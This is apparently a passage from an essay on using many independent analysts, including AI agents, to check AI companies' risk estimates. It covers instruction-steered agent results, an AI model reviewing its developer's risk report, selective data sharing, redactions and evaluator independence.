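Recruiting 58 teams of each kind is expensive, but an organiser can run hundreds of AI agents in a day. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave AI agents a fixed dataset and a hypothesis, let each agent carry out a complete analysis, and used another AI system to remove runs with invalid methods. On all three datasets they used, the agents produced widely varying results and often disagreed about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

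Changing the persona an agent was told to adopt, or the language model behind it, also shifted the distribution of results, even among runs that passed the check. An organisation could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the agents' instructions, without altering data or using an invalid method.

The same weakness makes AI agents useful for mapping a multiverse. An organiser could give the time-horizon data to agents under three instructions: one neutral, one asking for the strongest case for fast progress, and one asking for the strongest case for slow progress. Suppose the median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2030 respectively. An organisation that forecast 2027 would then match the median from the agents told to argue for fast progress. This would not show why people at the organisation made the choices behind their forecast, because instructing an agent does not reproduce the effect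 of a salary on a person. Agents also share training data, so their failure to consider some method is poor evidence that the method is unreasonable.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a single agent, a version of its Mythos 5 model, check a draft of its risk report for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The agent had access to internal messages, documents and code. Its review took 24 minutes and began with a note that a Claude model was reviewing its own developer's assessment. Such a reviewer can search far more documents than a person could, and people can verify any omission it finds. A finding of no problems would be much weaker evidence, since Anthropic trained the model and wrote the instructions. Repeating the review with other companies' models and differently worded instructions would show how much the result depended on the model and the wording.

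### Selected evidence and willing analysts

Giving many analysts the same data does not reveal bias in how the data were selected, which is a problem if someone with a stake in the result selected them. Suppose a company has 100 test results, of which 30 are worrying, and shares 50 that include only 5 of the worrying ones. Every outside team will estimate a rate near 10% instead of 30%, and a multiverse analysis will show that the estimate hardly depends on the method. To catch this, outsiders need to draw the sample themselves from a complete list of tests.

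Confidentiality can have a similar effect on readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But the report also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second and third team would be most useful in such cases. Several teams could work under the same confidentiality agreement and publish only their estimates and choices of method.

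The people who volunteer may not be typical either. In the immigration experiment, researchers knew that the organisers would see their answers about immigration, so some may have hidden unpopular views, which would make any effect harder to detect. The teams also had little at stake, since they weren't advising a government or writing their own papers. Bias could be stronger when an analyst's employer has billions of dollars at risk. But company staff who volunteer for a study of bias may be unusually careful, or unusually critical of their employer. Drawing teams at random from staff lists would help if most of those chosen took part.

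Agreement among teams can also come from shared assumptions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties make METR and Anthropic more likely to miss the same errors, though they do not show that METR's reviews are wrong, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's methods.

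An organiser can reduce this problem by asking worried researchers, sceptics and people from outside the field to each list defensible choices before seeing any results, then reporting the range for each group's list as well as for the combined one. If company teams leaned towards lower risk under every list, the finding would not depend on who decided which choices were defensible. If they leaned that way only under the worried researchers' list, the dispute over the immigration study would probably recur.
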